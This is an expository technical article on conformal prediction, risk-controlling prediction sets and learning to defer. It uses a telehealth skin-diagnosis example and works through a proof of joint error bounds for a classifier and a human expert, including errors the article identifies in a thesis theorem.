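# Joint risk guarantees for a model's predictions and a human expert's decisions

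## Prediction sets, deferral and the errors of a combined system

Joint risk guarantees are statistical bounds on the errors of a decision system in which a machine-learning model and a human expert share the work. The user first sets a model limit, α_M, on how often the model may miss the true answer, and a human limit, α_H, on how often the expert may be wrong. A calibration procedure then uses a sample of past cases to choose the system's settings so that errors on new cases stay within these limits. Much of the mathematics comes from conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing in the late 1990s and which works with any model.

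*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a telehealth doctor who looks at a photograph of a patient's skin condition and can also consult an image classifier. The classifier gives each possible diagnosis a score between 0 and 1. The scores sum to 1 like probabilities, but in a deep neural network they need not match real frequencies, so a doctor who reads "melanoma, 0.7" cannot assume that seven in ten such patients have melanoma. Conformal prediction uses these unreliable scores to produce a prediction set, a list of candidate diagnoses with a limit on how often it omits the true one.

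### Building a prediction set

The most widely used version, split conformal prediction, adds a calibration step without changing the trained classifier. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the procedure. The user chooses a nonconformity score s(x, y), which is high when diagnosis y fits photograph x badly. A simple choice is one minus the classifier's number for y. The user also sets aside a calibration set of n photographs with confirmed diagnoses that were not used in training. The user computes the score of the true diagnosis for each of these photographs and sorts the n scores from smallest to largest. The set threshold λ_S is the score in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α_M)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. For a new patient, the prediction set contains every diagnosis whose score is at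 most λ_S.

With 99 calibration cases and a model limit of 10%, the position is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so λ_S is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.82, the set includes every diagnosis to which the classifier assigns 0.18 or more. A blurred photograph with 0.46 for melanoma, 0.31 for a benign mole, 0.19 for psoriasis and 0.04 for eczema yields a set of three diagnoses, and a sharp one with 0.95 for a benign mole yields a set of one.

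This method relies on a single assumption, exchangeability. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) defines a sequence of random variables as exchangeable when every reordering has the same joint distribution. Independent draws from one population satisfy the definition, and so do draws without replacement from a finite pool, which are not independent. If the new patient and the 99 calibration cases are exchangeable and no two scores tie, the new patient's score (the score of the true diagnosis, which is still unknown) is equally likely to occupy any of the 100 places in the sorted order. It is no larger than λ_S exactly when it occupies one of the first 90 places. This happens with probability 90/100, and when it does, the set contains the true diagnosis.

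The general statement is

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α_M,

where X is the new photograph, Y the true diagnosis and C(X) the prediction set. The left-hand side is the coverage, and one minus it is the miscoverage. Without ties, coverage also cannot exceed 1 − α_M + 1/(n + 1), so the sets are not much more cautious than the user asked for.

This argument does not depend on the classifier's accuracy, which affects the size of the sets. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that if the scores were pure noise, the sets would be random samples of the labels, just large enough to reach the required coverage. Too small a calibration set also makes the sets larger. With 99 cases and a limit below 1%, the formula gives a position beyond the 99th score, so the only valid set is the one that lists every diagnosis. The calibration set and the new patients must come from the same population, though the training data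 need not. This assumption can fail in practice, for instance when the clinic starts to serve an older population than the one it calibrated on.

The coverage statement is also marginal, meaning that it averages over patients. In an example from Angelopoulos and Bates, group A makes up 90% of the population and group B 10%, so sets that always contain the truth for group A and never for group B have 90% coverage. Conditional coverage, which is coverage of at least 90% for every individual value of X, cannot be guaranteed without assumptions about the distribution of the data. Calibrating separately within groups that the user names beforehand gives a guarantee for each group, but each group then needs enough calibration cases of its own. Hullman and colleagues found applied papers that wrongly present the ordinary guarantee as "personalized". A doctor cannot read the 90% as the chance that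 the list for a particular patient contains the truth.

### On average, or with probability 1 − δ

The coverage probability averages over both new patients and calibration sets, but a clinic calibrates once and keeps the resulting threshold. The true coverage for that one calibration set may be above or below 90%. When scores do not tie, true coverage across possible calibration sets follows a Beta distribution with parameters n + 1 − l and l, where l is (n + 1)α_M rounded down. With 99 cases and a 10% limit, this is Beta(90, 10), which has a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of about 0.03. About 46% of calibration sets leave the clinic with true coverage below 90%. Coverage varies less with more calibration data, and with 1,000 cases it typically lies between 88% and 92%.

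Two families of methods extend this by replacing miscoverage with a general loss, whose expected value is the risk. They differ in how they treat the random draw of the calibration data.

Conformal risk control keeps the guarantee on average. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, consider any loss that is at most B and never rises as the threshold λ rises and the set grows. Their procedure picks the smallest λ for which

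(sum of the calibration losses at λ + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the limit on the risk. The extra B stands in for the new case, as though it suffered the worst possible loss. The expected loss on a new case is then at most α, again over both draws. Miscoverage is the special case in which each loss is 0 or 1 and B = 1. With 99 cases and a limit of 10%, the condition becomes misses + 1 ≤ 10, so the threshold may miss at most nine calibration cases, which returns the 90th smallest score. One of their tests used images of gut polyps, with the loss defined as the share of polyp pixels that the prediction left out and a limit of 0.1. After calibration on 1,000 images, the average loss on the remaining 781 was 0.0987 over 1,000 random splits, with a standard deviation of 0.0114. So the average met the limit, and a good many single splits did not, although some of that spread comes from the finite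 test sample.

Risk-controlling prediction sets move the calibration draw outside the average. Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, require that

P(risk ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ,

where the probability is over the calibration set alone and δ, the failure probability, is the chance that the clinic drew an unlucky one. They assume independent draws from one population, a little more than exchangeability. Their illustration is a classifier of brain scans in which leaving out a stroke costs 100 and leaving out a normal finding costs 0.1, so that limiting the risk pushes dangerous diagnoses into the set even at low estimated probability. The procedure computes, for each threshold, an upper confidence bound on the true risk, and then takes the smallest threshold from which that bound stays below α all the way up.

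The stronger guarantee requires a more conservative threshold. The simplest confidence bound, from Hoeffding's inequality, adds √(ln(1/δ)/2n) to the observed risk. For δ = 0.10 and n = 99, that margin is 0.108, which exceeds the 10% limit, so no threshold qualifies. With 1,000 cases the margin shrinks to 0.034, and thresholds with an observed miscoverage below 6.6% qualify. Bates and colleagues use this bound as an introductory example and recommend an exact binomial calculation for losses that are 0 or 1. For the 99 patients, that calculation allows five misses, where split conformal prediction allows nine, so λ_S moves from the 90th to the 94th smallest score. The sets grow somewhat, and the chance that true coverage is below 90% drops from about 46% to about 6%.

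The second kind of promise is the one that matters for a clinic that calibrates once. Babbar (2022), in *Set Valued Predictions for Human-AI Teams*, describes checking it by splitting the data at random many times, recalibrating each time, and counting the splits in which the risk exceeds the limit. This should happen in about a fraction δ of the splits. A dual guarantee is a promise of this kind that, with probability at least 1 − δ, both the model's risk is at most α_M and the human's risk is at most α_H.

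Both families rely on monotonicity, the requirement that the loss never increases as the threshold rises. Without it, conformal risk control can give an expected loss arbitrarily close to the maximum B, whatever limit the user set. One repair replaces the loss at each threshold with the highest loss at that threshold or any larger one. This restores the guarantee, though Angelopoulos and colleagues expect useful thresholds only where the loss was already nearly monotone. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this repair with a version that makes only the average curve monotone. The averaged version gives a lower curve, but it applies the limit directly, without the finite-sample correction. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) splits the original proof into two steps. The first shows that monotone losses keep the chosen threshold stable when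 one case is removed from the data, and the second shows that this stability gives risk control. In principle, a stable procedure could therefore control risk without monotone losses.

This matters for teams of models and experts because an expert's error rate is usually not monotone in anything the user can adjust. If the clinic sends fewer photographs to the doctor, those it still sends may be harder or easier, so the doctor's error rate can rise or fall. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) drops the monotonicity requirement by testing each threshold setting as a separate hypothesis.

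### Learning to defer

Prediction sets can be too long to be useful. A list of 15 possible diagnoses, for example, hardly helps a doctor. In *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams*, Babbar, Bhatt and Weller (2022) trained a classifier on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 categories, and one standard conformal method gave more than 15 labels for a fifth of the images. An alternative for such cases is deferral, in which the expert decides without a prediction set.

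Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, formulate the choice with two functions. A classifier h produces a diagnosis h(X), and a rejector r outputs 0 when the classifier should answer and 1 when the expert should. If M is the expert's answer, the loss of the system is

L(h, r) = E[ 1{h(X) ≠ Y} · 1{r(X) = 0} + 1{M ≠ Y} · 1{r(X) = 1} ],

where 1{·} equals one if the condition in the braces holds and zero otherwise. Each case thus contributes the error of whoever answered it. The best possible rule follows directly. The classifier should name the most probable diagnosis, and the case should go to the expert when the expert's chance of being right on such a photograph is at least as high as the classifier's.

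Suppose that the classifier's top diagnosis for a photograph has a true probability of 0.62. The case should go to the doctor if the doctor is right on 80% of similar photographs, but stay with the classifier if the doctor is right on only 55%. Older work on rejection assigned a fixed penalty c to abstaining, so the system abstained whenever its confidence fell below 1 − c, regardless of the expert's accuracy. The expert may also have information that the photograph lacks, such as the patient's answers to questions, which makes a correct human answer more likely without changing the model's input.

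Nobody knows these probabilities exactly, so a training procedure has to estimate the rule from past cases that record both the true diagnosis and the expert's answer. Mozannar and Sontag add a deferral output to the classifier and train it with a modified version of cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers. The loss falls as the classifier puts more weight on the true diagnosis and, in cases the expert got right, on the deferral output. They prove that the ideal minimiser of this loss reproduces the best rule. They also show why training the classifier and the deferral rule together can help. In their toy example, the expert is perfect on the larger of two groups of patients, and the classifier can draw only straight boundaries. Trained alone, the classifier compromises between the groups and probably fits neither well, whereas joint training lets it concentrate on the smaller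 group.

Later work generalised the penalty for deferring a case. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) lets the penalty include the expert's time as well as the expert's errors, and *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) covers several experts, each with a separate penalty.

Calibration is easier with a numerical deferral score than with the rejector's yes-or-no output. The score could be, for example, the estimated chance that the expert is right minus the estimated chance that the classifier is right. The system sends a case to the expert when the score is above a deferral threshold λ_D, which the user can adjust after training, much as λ_S adjusts the boundary of the prediction set.

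Training of this kind lowers the total loss but doesn't limit either party's share of it. For example, two systems might each defer 20% of patients to a doctor. In the first, the classifier errs on 5% of the cases it keeps and the doctor errs on 20% of the deferred ones, for a total of 4% + 4% = 8% of all patients. In the second, the classifier errs on 10% of its cases and the doctor on none, which also totals 8%, so both systems have the same loss. A hospital that limits each party's error rate to 10% could accept only the second system.

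### Three ways to divide the work

A system can combine prediction sets with human judgment at different stages of a decision, and the errors to bound depend on the stage.

In the arrangement closest to learning to defer, the model passes some cases to the expert and outputs prediction sets for the rest. The model errs when its prediction set omits the true label, and the expert errs by answering a deferred case wrongly. Babbar and colleagues calibrate such a system by first removing from the calibration set every case that the rule would defer. If the rule defers 20 of the 99 photographs, 79 remain, and λ_S becomes the 72nd smallest of their scores. Because training fixed the deferral rule before calibration, the remaining cases and a new non-deferred case are still exchangeable, so a non-deferred patient's prediction set contains the true label with probability at least 90%.

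That bound does not cover the doctor's errors. Suppose the system defers 200 of 1,000 new patients. On average, the sets for the other 800 omit the true diagnosis at most about 80 times, whether the doctor misdiagnoses 10 of the 200 or 120. The two kinds of error concern different patients, and the calibration used none of the doctor's answers. Babbar and colleagues observe that deferring the photographs with the largest sets does not ensure that the expert will do well on them. Photographs that are hard for a classifier may well be hard for doctors too, so the doctor's overall accuracy is a poor guide to accuracy on the deferred cases. Any bound on the doctor's accuracy on those cases needs calibration cases that include the doctor's answers.

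A system can also show the expert a prediction set in every case and leave the final choice to the expert. The model's error is the same as before, a set without the true label. The human's error is now a wrong final answer, and it concerns the same patients. If the doctor has to pick from the set, the relation between the two is simple arithmetic:

P(final answer wrong) = P(truth not in the set) + P(truth in the set, doctor picks another label).

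The human error rate is therefore at least as high as the miscoverage rate, but limiting miscoverage does not limit how high human error can go. If coverage is 92% and a doctor picks the correct diagnosis in three quarters of the covered cases, the final answer is right for 69% of patients and wrong for 31%. A set that lists every diagnosis has perfect coverage but does not help the doctor choose.

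The size of the second term depends on how people use a set, and the set gives them little guidance because it does not show which of its labels are more credible. Hullman and colleagues collect several strategies from earlier studies. In an image-labelling task, some participants formed a judgment and then checked whether the set contained it, while others used the set to narrow down the labels they considered. Clinicians in interviews described ruling out conditions that would make a treatment dangerous. A person who treats all labels in a set as equally likely and picks one at random will be right a third of the time when a set of three contains the truth. The coverage is the same whichever strategy people use. If the doctor may also answer from outside the set, the rate at which sets omit the truth is no longer a lower bound on the error rate, because a good doctor can overrule a set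 that omits the truth. A bad set can also mislead experts and cause counterfactual harm, in which an expert gets a case wrong with the system's help that they would have got right alone.

The order can be reversed, with the expert going first. The doctor proposes one or more diagnoses, and the model revises the proposal by adding or removing labels. The doctor errs by omitting the true diagnosis. The model can err by removing a true diagnosis that the doctor proposed or by failing to add one that the doctor missed. Suppose the model keeps the true diagnosis 95% of the time when the doctor proposed it and adds it 30% of the time when the doctor did not. If the doctor's proposals contain the true diagnosis for 90% of patients, the revised list contains it for 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 30% = 88.5% of patients. If the doctor's proposals contain it for 60%, the figure is 69%. The model's two error rates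 are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the doctor's error rate, which rises from 10% to 40%.

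## A proof that bounds both errors when the model can defer

Babbar and colleagues' calibration method does not bound the doctor's error rate on deferred patients. Theorem 2, in an appendix to Babbar's thesis, uses calibration cases that record the doctor's answers to bound that rate together with how often the prediction sets miss the correct label. The theorem is not in Babbar's paper with Bhatt and Weller, whose supplement instead proves that the sets for non-deferred cases contain fewer wrong labels on average if deferral leaves the classifier with cases on which its expected loss is lower.

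### The system and its two bounds

The deferral score r(X) lies between 0 and 1, and the system sends a case to the expert if r(X) ≥ λ_D. Otherwise it outputs

C(X) = {y : τ(X, y) ≥ λ_S},

where τ(X, y) is a conformity score, high when label y fits the case well. The nonconformity score in the earlier examples ran the other way. If τ is simply the classifier's number for y, the old threshold of 0.82 becomes λ_S = 0.18, and lowering λ_S makes the sets larger.

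With λ_D = 0.6 and λ_S = 0.18, the blurred photograph from the earlier example stays with the classifier if its deferral score is 0.35, and the classifier returns the same set of three diagnoses. A photograph with a deferral score of 0.7 goes to the doctor without a set.

The theorem allows any deferral policy, any classifier and any expert. In words, Babbar promises coverage of at least 1 − α_M on non-deferred cases and an average 0–1 loss (that is, an error rate) below α_H for the expert on deferred ones. The chance that either bound fails is at most δ. The formulas in the theorem are

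P(truth not in C(X) | case not deferred) ≤ α_M,

P(case deferred | expert wrong) ≤ α_H.

The formula for the expert does not match the words, because it conditions on the expert's error and not on deferral. The proof itself estimates the expert's error rate among deferred calibration cases, so the two risks it can control are

R_H(λ_D) = P(expert wrong | r(X) ≥ λ_D),

R_M(λ_D, λ_S) = P(truth not in C(X) | r(X) < λ_D).

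Babbar writes deferral as an empty prediction set. A non-deferred case can also have an empty set, if no label reaches λ_S, so the notation doesn't distinguish the two cases. Angelopoulos and colleagues, whose *Learn then Test* is the basis of the proof, avoid this ambiguity by always including the top-ranked label. Conditioning on the deferral score, as in R_H and R_M, also avoids it, and an empty set then counts as a miss.

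The deferral threshold λ_D affects both risks, and either may rise or fall when it changes. The set threshold λ_S affects only R_M, and lowering it enlarges the sets, so R_M cannot rise. Methods that require a monotone risk could therefore choose λ_S once λ_D was fixed, but not λ_D itself.

### Threshold pairs as hypotheses

To apply Learn then Test, the user first writes down a finite grid Λ of threshold pairs λ = (λ_D, λ_S), for example five values of λ_D combined with ten of λ_S. The grid must not depend on the calibration data. For each pair, the null hypothesis is that the pair is unsafe:

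H(λ): R_H(λ_D) > α_H or R_M(λ_D, λ_S) > α_M.

Rejecting H(λ) means certifying the pair. The parameter δ is the highest acceptable probability that at least one certified pair in the grid breaks a limit.

Babbar writes the null hypotheses as R ≤ α, the opposite of the R > α that Angelopoulos and colleagues use. This is almost certainly a slip, because the rest of the proof keeps pairs with small p-values and concludes that their risks are within the limits, which makes sense only if the nulls are R > α. With the nulls as printed, a small p-value would be evidence that a risk exceeds its limit, and the procedure would keep the wrong pairs. The two limits are also swapped between the theorem and its proof, so α₁ is the model's limit in one and the expert's in the other.

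The evidence against H(λ) takes the form of a p-value, a number that rarely comes out small when the null hypothesis is true. A p-value p is valid if, whenever the null hypothesis holds,

P(p ≤ u) ≤ u for every u between 0 and 1.

A clinic that certifies a pair only when p ≤ 0.002 will therefore certify an unsafe pair with probability at most 0.002.

Each risk has its own p-value. Suppose that λ_D defers n_D calibration cases and the doctor gets k of them wrong. The exact binomial p-value is

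p_H = P(Bin(n_D, α_H) ≤ k),

the probability of k or fewer errors in n_D independent cases if the error rate were exactly α_H. If the true rate is higher, so few errors are even less likely, which is why the p-value is valid. The model's p-value, p_M, has the same form, with the number of answered cases, the limit α_M and the number of sets that omit the truth.

The binomial formula holds for any number of deferred cases n_D, even though n_D is random. The deferral score depends only on the photograph, so once the scores have determined which calibration cases go to the doctor, the outcomes of those cases are still independent draws from the population of deferred patients, each with error probability R_H. The formula requires independent draws, which Angelopoulos and colleagues assume throughout. Exchangeability alone would not be enough.

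They use the same calculation for selective classification, in which a classifier answers only when its top score exceeds a threshold. The risk here is the classifier's error rate on the images it answers. In a test on ImageNet, a large image collection, they excluded thresholds that left fewer than 25 answered images.

Some losses take values between 0 and 1. A missed melanoma might cost 1, for instance, and a missed eczema 0.1. For these, Angelopoulos and colleagues use the Hoeffding–Bentkus p-value, which combines two inequalities. If the average loss R̂ on n cases is below the limit α, it equals

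min( exp(−n·h(R̂, α)), e·P(Bin(n, α) ≤ ⌈nR̂⌉) ),

where h(a, b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)) and e ≈ 2.718.

### Why the larger p-value is enough

The p-value of the pair is the larger of the two,

p(λ) = max(p_H, p_M),

so the clinic certifies a pair only if both tests give small values. Running two tests often means two chances of a mistake, and the usual remedy is to allow each test half of δ. Here that would be unnecessary. Angelopoulos and colleagues state the result, and Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing*, give a short proof.

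Suppose that H(λ) is true because the doctor's error rate is above α_H. The pair can pass at level u only if p_H ≤ u, and since p_H is valid, the probability of that is at most u. The model's test has to give a small value as well, which can only make passing less likely. If it is the model that breaks its limit, the same argument works with p_M. If both limits are broken, the pair has to get past both tests, and either test alone already keeps the probability at or below u. So whenever H(λ) is true,

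P(p(λ) ≤ u) ≤ u,

whether or not the two tests are independent.

With 200 deferred cases and a 10% limit on the expert's error rate, for instance, a test at level 0.002 allows at most 8 expert errors. If the expert's true error rate is just over 10%, the probability of 8 or fewer errors is about 0.0014. The pair cannot pass with a higher probability than that, however good the prediction sets are.

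Splitting δ would make sense for a weaker claim, that at least one of the two risks is within its limit. The clinic would then accept a pair if the smaller p-value was small enough, so a pair that exceeded both limits would have two chances of being wrongly accepted.

The argument works for any number of limits. Angelopoulos and colleagues apply it to an object detector with three limits, which cover how well it finds, outlines and names the objects in an image. They tested 6,250 combinations of three thresholds on 3,000 calibration images. A hospital with two doctors could similarly set a separate limit for each, provided the calibration cases record both doctors' answers.

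In the thesis's experiments, Babbar first tunes λ_D until the human bound holds with probability 1 − δ, then fixes it and tunes λ_S for the model's bound at the same level, instead of using the paired test. A note adds that a joint guarantee would require δ/2 for each step. The halving is needed because either step can fail, and the probabilities of the two failures add up. The first step may choose a λ_D for which the doctor's error rate is too high, and even if it does not, the second may choose a λ_S for which the sets are too small. Even with δ halved, the same calibration cases choose λ_D and then test λ_S, so the deferral threshold used in the second test depends on that test's own data. Tuning λ_S on fresh cases would remove this dependence.

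### Correcting for the number of pairs

If the clinic tested a single pair, it could use the full level δ = 0.1. Testing many pairs at that level would make it too likely that an unsafe one passes. If all 50 pairs in a grid were unsafe, each had a 10% chance of passing, and the tests were independent, at least one pair would pass with probability 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 99.5%.

The Bonferroni correction divides δ by the number of pairs and keeps

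Λ̂ = {λ in Λ : p(λ) ≤ δ/|Λ|},

where |Λ| is the size of the grid. Each unsafe pair enters Λ̂ with probability at most δ/|Λ|. The grid contains at most |Λ| unsafe pairs, and the probability that at least one of several events occurs is never more than the sum of their probabilities. Therefore

P(Λ̂ contains an unsafe pair) ≤ |Λ| · δ/|Λ| = δ.

This proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, every pair in Λ̂ has R_H ≤ α_H and R_M ≤ α_M. The tests are dependent because they all use the same calibration cases, but the proof does not require independence.

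Because the statement covers all the certified pairs at once, the clinic can choose among them by any rule, even one that reuses the calibration cases. It could take the pair with the smallest average set or, as Babbar suggests, one that keeps deferrals within a limit of, say, 20%. Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues show that a random mixture of certified settings is also safe. If one certified pair defers 10% of patients and another defers 30%, tossing a coin for each patient to choose between them gives a deferral rate of 20%. The doctor's error rate under the mixture is a weighted average of the two pairs' rates, so it cannot exceed α_H if neither of them does.

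Λ̂ may also be empty. Babbar notes that some limits cannot be met with a given expert, deferral policy or sample size, and the procedure of Angelopoulos and colleagues returns no setting in such cases.

### One pair in numbers

Suppose the clinic has 1,000 calibration cases, sets both limits to 10% and δ to 0.1, and tests 50 pairs. A pair then needs a p-value of at most 0.1/50 = 0.002. With one of the pairs, the model defers 200 cases, and the doctor gets 6 of them wrong, an observed rate of 3%. The model answers the other 800 with prediction sets, and 48 of those sets omit the true diagnosis, an observed rate of 6%.

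For the p-values, Babbar refers to concentration inequalities such as Hoeffding's. Written as a p-value instead of a margin on the observed risk, Hoeffding's inequality gives

p = exp(−2n(α − R̂)²)

for n cases with an observed rate R̂ below α. For this pair,

p_H = exp(−2 × 200 × 0.07²) = exp(−1.96) ≈ 0.14,

p_M = exp(−2 × 800 × 0.04²) = exp(−2.56) ≈ 0.08.

The larger value is 0.14, about seventy times the permitted 0.002, so the pair fails. With 200 deferred cases, the pair would fail even if the doctor made no errors, because the doctor's value would still be exp(−4) ≈ 0.018.

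Hoeffding's inequality is this weak because it has to hold for every loss between 0 and 1, including losses that vary much more than this one. An error indicator with a mean of 0.1 has a variance of 0.09, while the largest possible variance is 0.25. The exact binomial calculation uses the actual distribution of the number of errors:

p_H = P(Bin(200, 0.1) ≤ 6) ≈ 0.00015,

p_M = P(Bin(800, 0.1) ≤ 48) ≈ 0.00004.

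If both rates were at their limits, the clinic would expect 20 expert errors and 80 misses, so counts as low as 6 and 48 would be very unlikely. The larger p-value is now 0.00015, and the same pair passes easily. It would still pass with 8 expert errors and 56 misses, but either 9 expert errors or 57 misses would make it fail. The Hoeffding–Bentkus formula gives p-values of about 0.0004 and 0.0001, so the pair would also pass with that formula.

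A normal approximation can instead make the p-value too small. Babbar uses one in the experiments because it produces smaller sets than Hoeffding's inequality, and describes it as asymptotically valid, meaning valid as the sample grows without limit. For this pair it would put p_H at about three in a billion, tens of thousands of times below the exact value. The approximation estimates the spread from the same six errors, and having so few errors makes that estimate small. This matters most in the tail, where Bonferroni levels such as 0.002 lie. The exact calculation is easy for 0–1 losses, so there is little reason to approximate.

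Another option is to turn the conditional error rate into an average over all cases. Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues do this for accuracy within a class by giving every case outside the class a loss equal to the limit. If we did the same for the doctor's errors, each of the 800 answered cases would have a loss of 0.1, and the average loss would be (6 + 80)/1,000 = 0.086. In the population, this average is at most 0.1 exactly when the doctor's error rate on deferred cases is at most 10%. But the answered cases bring the average so close to the limit that Hoeffding's inequality gives a p-value of 0.68, compared with 0.14 for the 200 deferred cases alone.

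### The precedent in outlier detection

The proof adapts an example from *Learn then Test* in which a classifier may encounter images unlike those it was built for. The system should refuse such outliers and return prediction sets for ordinary images. It applies one threshold to an outlier score and another to the label scores. The procedure limits both the share of ordinary images that the system wrongly refuses and the miscoverage among the images it accepts.

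Angelopoulos and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten categories, with limits of 5% and 1%, δ = 0.1 and 8,000 calibration images. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the procedure exceeded the limits about 10% of the time, the maximum rate set by δ. It also rejected more than 99% of the 10,000 ImageNet images used as outliers.

In Babbar's version, the cases that the expert gets right replace the outliers, because these are the cases the system should defer. Deferring a case that the expert gets wrong corresponds to refusing an ordinary image by mistake, which is why the theorem's formula conditions on the expert's error.

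The doctor's error rate is harder to control than the rate of wrongful refusals. Raising the outlier threshold makes the system refuse fewer images, so wrongful refusals can only become rarer, but the doctor's error rate may rise or fall as λ_D increases. All 8,000 calibration images count towards the rate of wrongful refusals at every threshold, whereas only the deferred cases can be used to estimate the doctor's error rate, and a higher λ_D leaves fewer of them.

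### Less conservative searches

The grid in the outlier example had 1,001 values for each threshold, or about a million pairs. A Bonferroni correction for that many pairs would set the level of each test at about 10⁻⁷, and the clinic could tolerate only one expert error in its 200 deferred cases. But most of the tests would be near-duplicates, because neighbouring pairs defer almost the same patients and produce almost the same sets, so they tend to pass or fail together. The correction therefore usually keeps the probability of certifying an unsafe pair far below δ, which is stricter than the clinic required.

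Fixed sequence testing avoids this if the user can put the pairs in a sensible order before looking at the calibration data. The user tests each pair at the full level δ, starting with the most promising, and stops when a pair fails. This is valid because the procedure can certify an unsafe pair only if it certifies the first unsafe pair on the list, which happens with probability at most δ, however long the list is. The guarantee holds even if the order is bad, but the procedure may then stop before it reaches a useful pair.

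For a given λ_D, the obvious order is to start with the lowest λ_S, which gives the largest sets, and raise it step by step. λ_D has no such order, so the clinic could run five sequences, one for each value of λ_D, and test each at δ/5 = 0.02. Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe a more flexible scheme, sequential graphical testing. Each pair starts with a share of δ, and when a pair passes, its share moves to pairs that have not yet passed, along links fixed in advance. In the outlier example, they used schemes of this kind to search the million pairs.

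They also tried replacing the separate tests with a single confidence bound that lies above the true risk at every threshold simultaneously, but it worked poorly. For the share of false labels in a prediction, the bound remained very conservative until the calibration set had around 100,000 cases.

If there is no obvious order for the tests, the user can use part of the calibration set to find one. In the version that Angelopoulos and colleagues call split fixed sequence testing, the user computes p-values on one part of the data and picks a path of settings where the p-values of all the risks are nearly equal. The user then tests the settings along this path using only the other part.

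Pareto Testing, the method of Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues, chooses the path differently and also considers objectives that the user wants to keep low but sets no limit on, such as the average set size. The user first uses one part of the data to find the Pareto front, the settings that no other setting beats on every objective. The clinic would drop any pair whose two error rates and average set size were all higher than those of some other pair. The user then sorts the remaining settings by their estimated p-values, smallest first, and runs fixed sequence testing on the other part of the data at the full level δ. The cases in that second part had no influence on the list, so the argument about the first unsafe pair still holds.

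Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues tested the method on BERT, a language model, which they modified so that it could skip some of its computation. Three thresholds, with 6,480 combinations of values, determined how much it skipped. They aimed to minimise computation while limiting the loss of accuracy. On five text-classification tasks, Pareto Testing used the least computation of all the risk-controlling methods they compared, at every limit they tried. Sorting by p-value alone gave settings that used more computation, because it did not separate settings with similar accuracy by how much computation they used. When they chose the best-looking setting without correcting for multiple tests, the loss of accuracy exceeded its limit more often than δ = 0.1 allows. These experiments involved no human experts, so they do not show how much the method would gain in a system that defers.

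The table illustrates the gain for the worked pair by showing how many expert errors and misses each search would allow, using exact binomial p-values and limits of 10%. The last row assumes that half of the 1,000 cases are used to find the order and that the other half consists of 100 deferred and 400 answered cases.

| Search | Level for each pair | Expert errors tolerated | Misses tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
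| Bonferroni over 50 pairs | 0.002 | 8 of 200 (4.0%) | 56 of 800 (7.0%) |
| Five sequences, one for each λ_D | 0.02 | 11 of 200 (5.5%) | 62 of 800 (7.8%) |
| One sequence, order known in advance | 0.1 | 14 of 200 (7.0%) | 68 of 800 (8.5%) |
| One sequence, order found on half the cases | 0.1 | 5 of 100 (5.0%) | 31 of 400 (7.8%) |

Every row has the same guarantee, and the rows differ only in how far the observed rates must be from the 10% limits. With 50 pairs, setting aside half of the data to find an order is only slightly better than the Bonferroni correction. With a million pairs, the last row would not change, while the Bonferroni correction would allow one expert error in 200.

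## Which human error is bounded

The formula in Theorem 2 and the words around it refer to two different rates, and a system can do well on one and badly on the other. To define them, suppose that the doctor reads every photograph, including those the classifier would keep. Each case is then one that the doctor gets right or wrong, whoever would answer it in practice. The two rates are

q = P(case deferred | doctor wrong),

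R_H = P(doctor wrong | case deferred).

The threshold pair in the earlier worked example deferred 200 of 1,000 calibration cases, and the doctor got 6 of the 200 wrong. Suppose the doctor would get 100 of the 1,000 cases wrong. Then q, the share of the doctor's errors that fall on deferred cases, is 6/100, or 6%, and R_H, the share of deferred cases the doctor gets wrong, is 6/200, or 3%. With a human limit of 5%, the observed R_H is within the limit but the observed q is above it.

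### What the proof estimates

In words, Babbar promises a limit on R_H, both in the theorem and in the thesis's abstract, but the formula (equation A.4) limits q, and the proof defines the human risk as q again (A.5). When Babbar turns to the calibration data, however, the estimate of this risk (A.7 and A.8) is

(deferred cases that the expert gets wrong) / (deferred cases).

As the calibration set grows, this fraction approaches R_H. To estimate q, Babbar would have had to divide the same count by the number of cases the expert gets wrong, whether deferred or not. The model's half of the theorem is consistent because its formula and its estimator both concern misses among non-deferred cases.

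The proof therefore works only if the human limit applies to R_H. Its later steps turn an observed fraction into a p-value, which is valid only for the rate that the fraction estimates. If a system defers every case, it also defers all the doctor's errors, so q is 100%, but the estimator gives the doctor's overall error rate, which is 10% here. With a human limit of 15% and 100 errors in 1,000 cases, the exact binomial p-value is about two in a million, so the procedure certifies the setting. That is correct if the limit applies to R_H but wrong if it applies to q.

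The formula follows from Babbar's analogy with outlier detection, so it is probably not a misprint. In that example, Angelopoulos and colleagues calibrate only on ordinary images, so they can divide the number of refusals by the size of the whole set. Babbar's calibration set also contains cases that the expert gets right, which have no counterpart in the outlier example. The estimator instead resembles the one for selective classification, which divides by the number of answered images.

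The simpler way to repair the theorem is to swap the two events in A.4 and A.5, which leaves the estimator and the rest of the proof unchanged. The other way is to keep the formula and divide by the number of expert errors. This second version would be easier to calibrate because raising λ_D can only remove cases from the deferred group, so q never rises, whereas R_H can.

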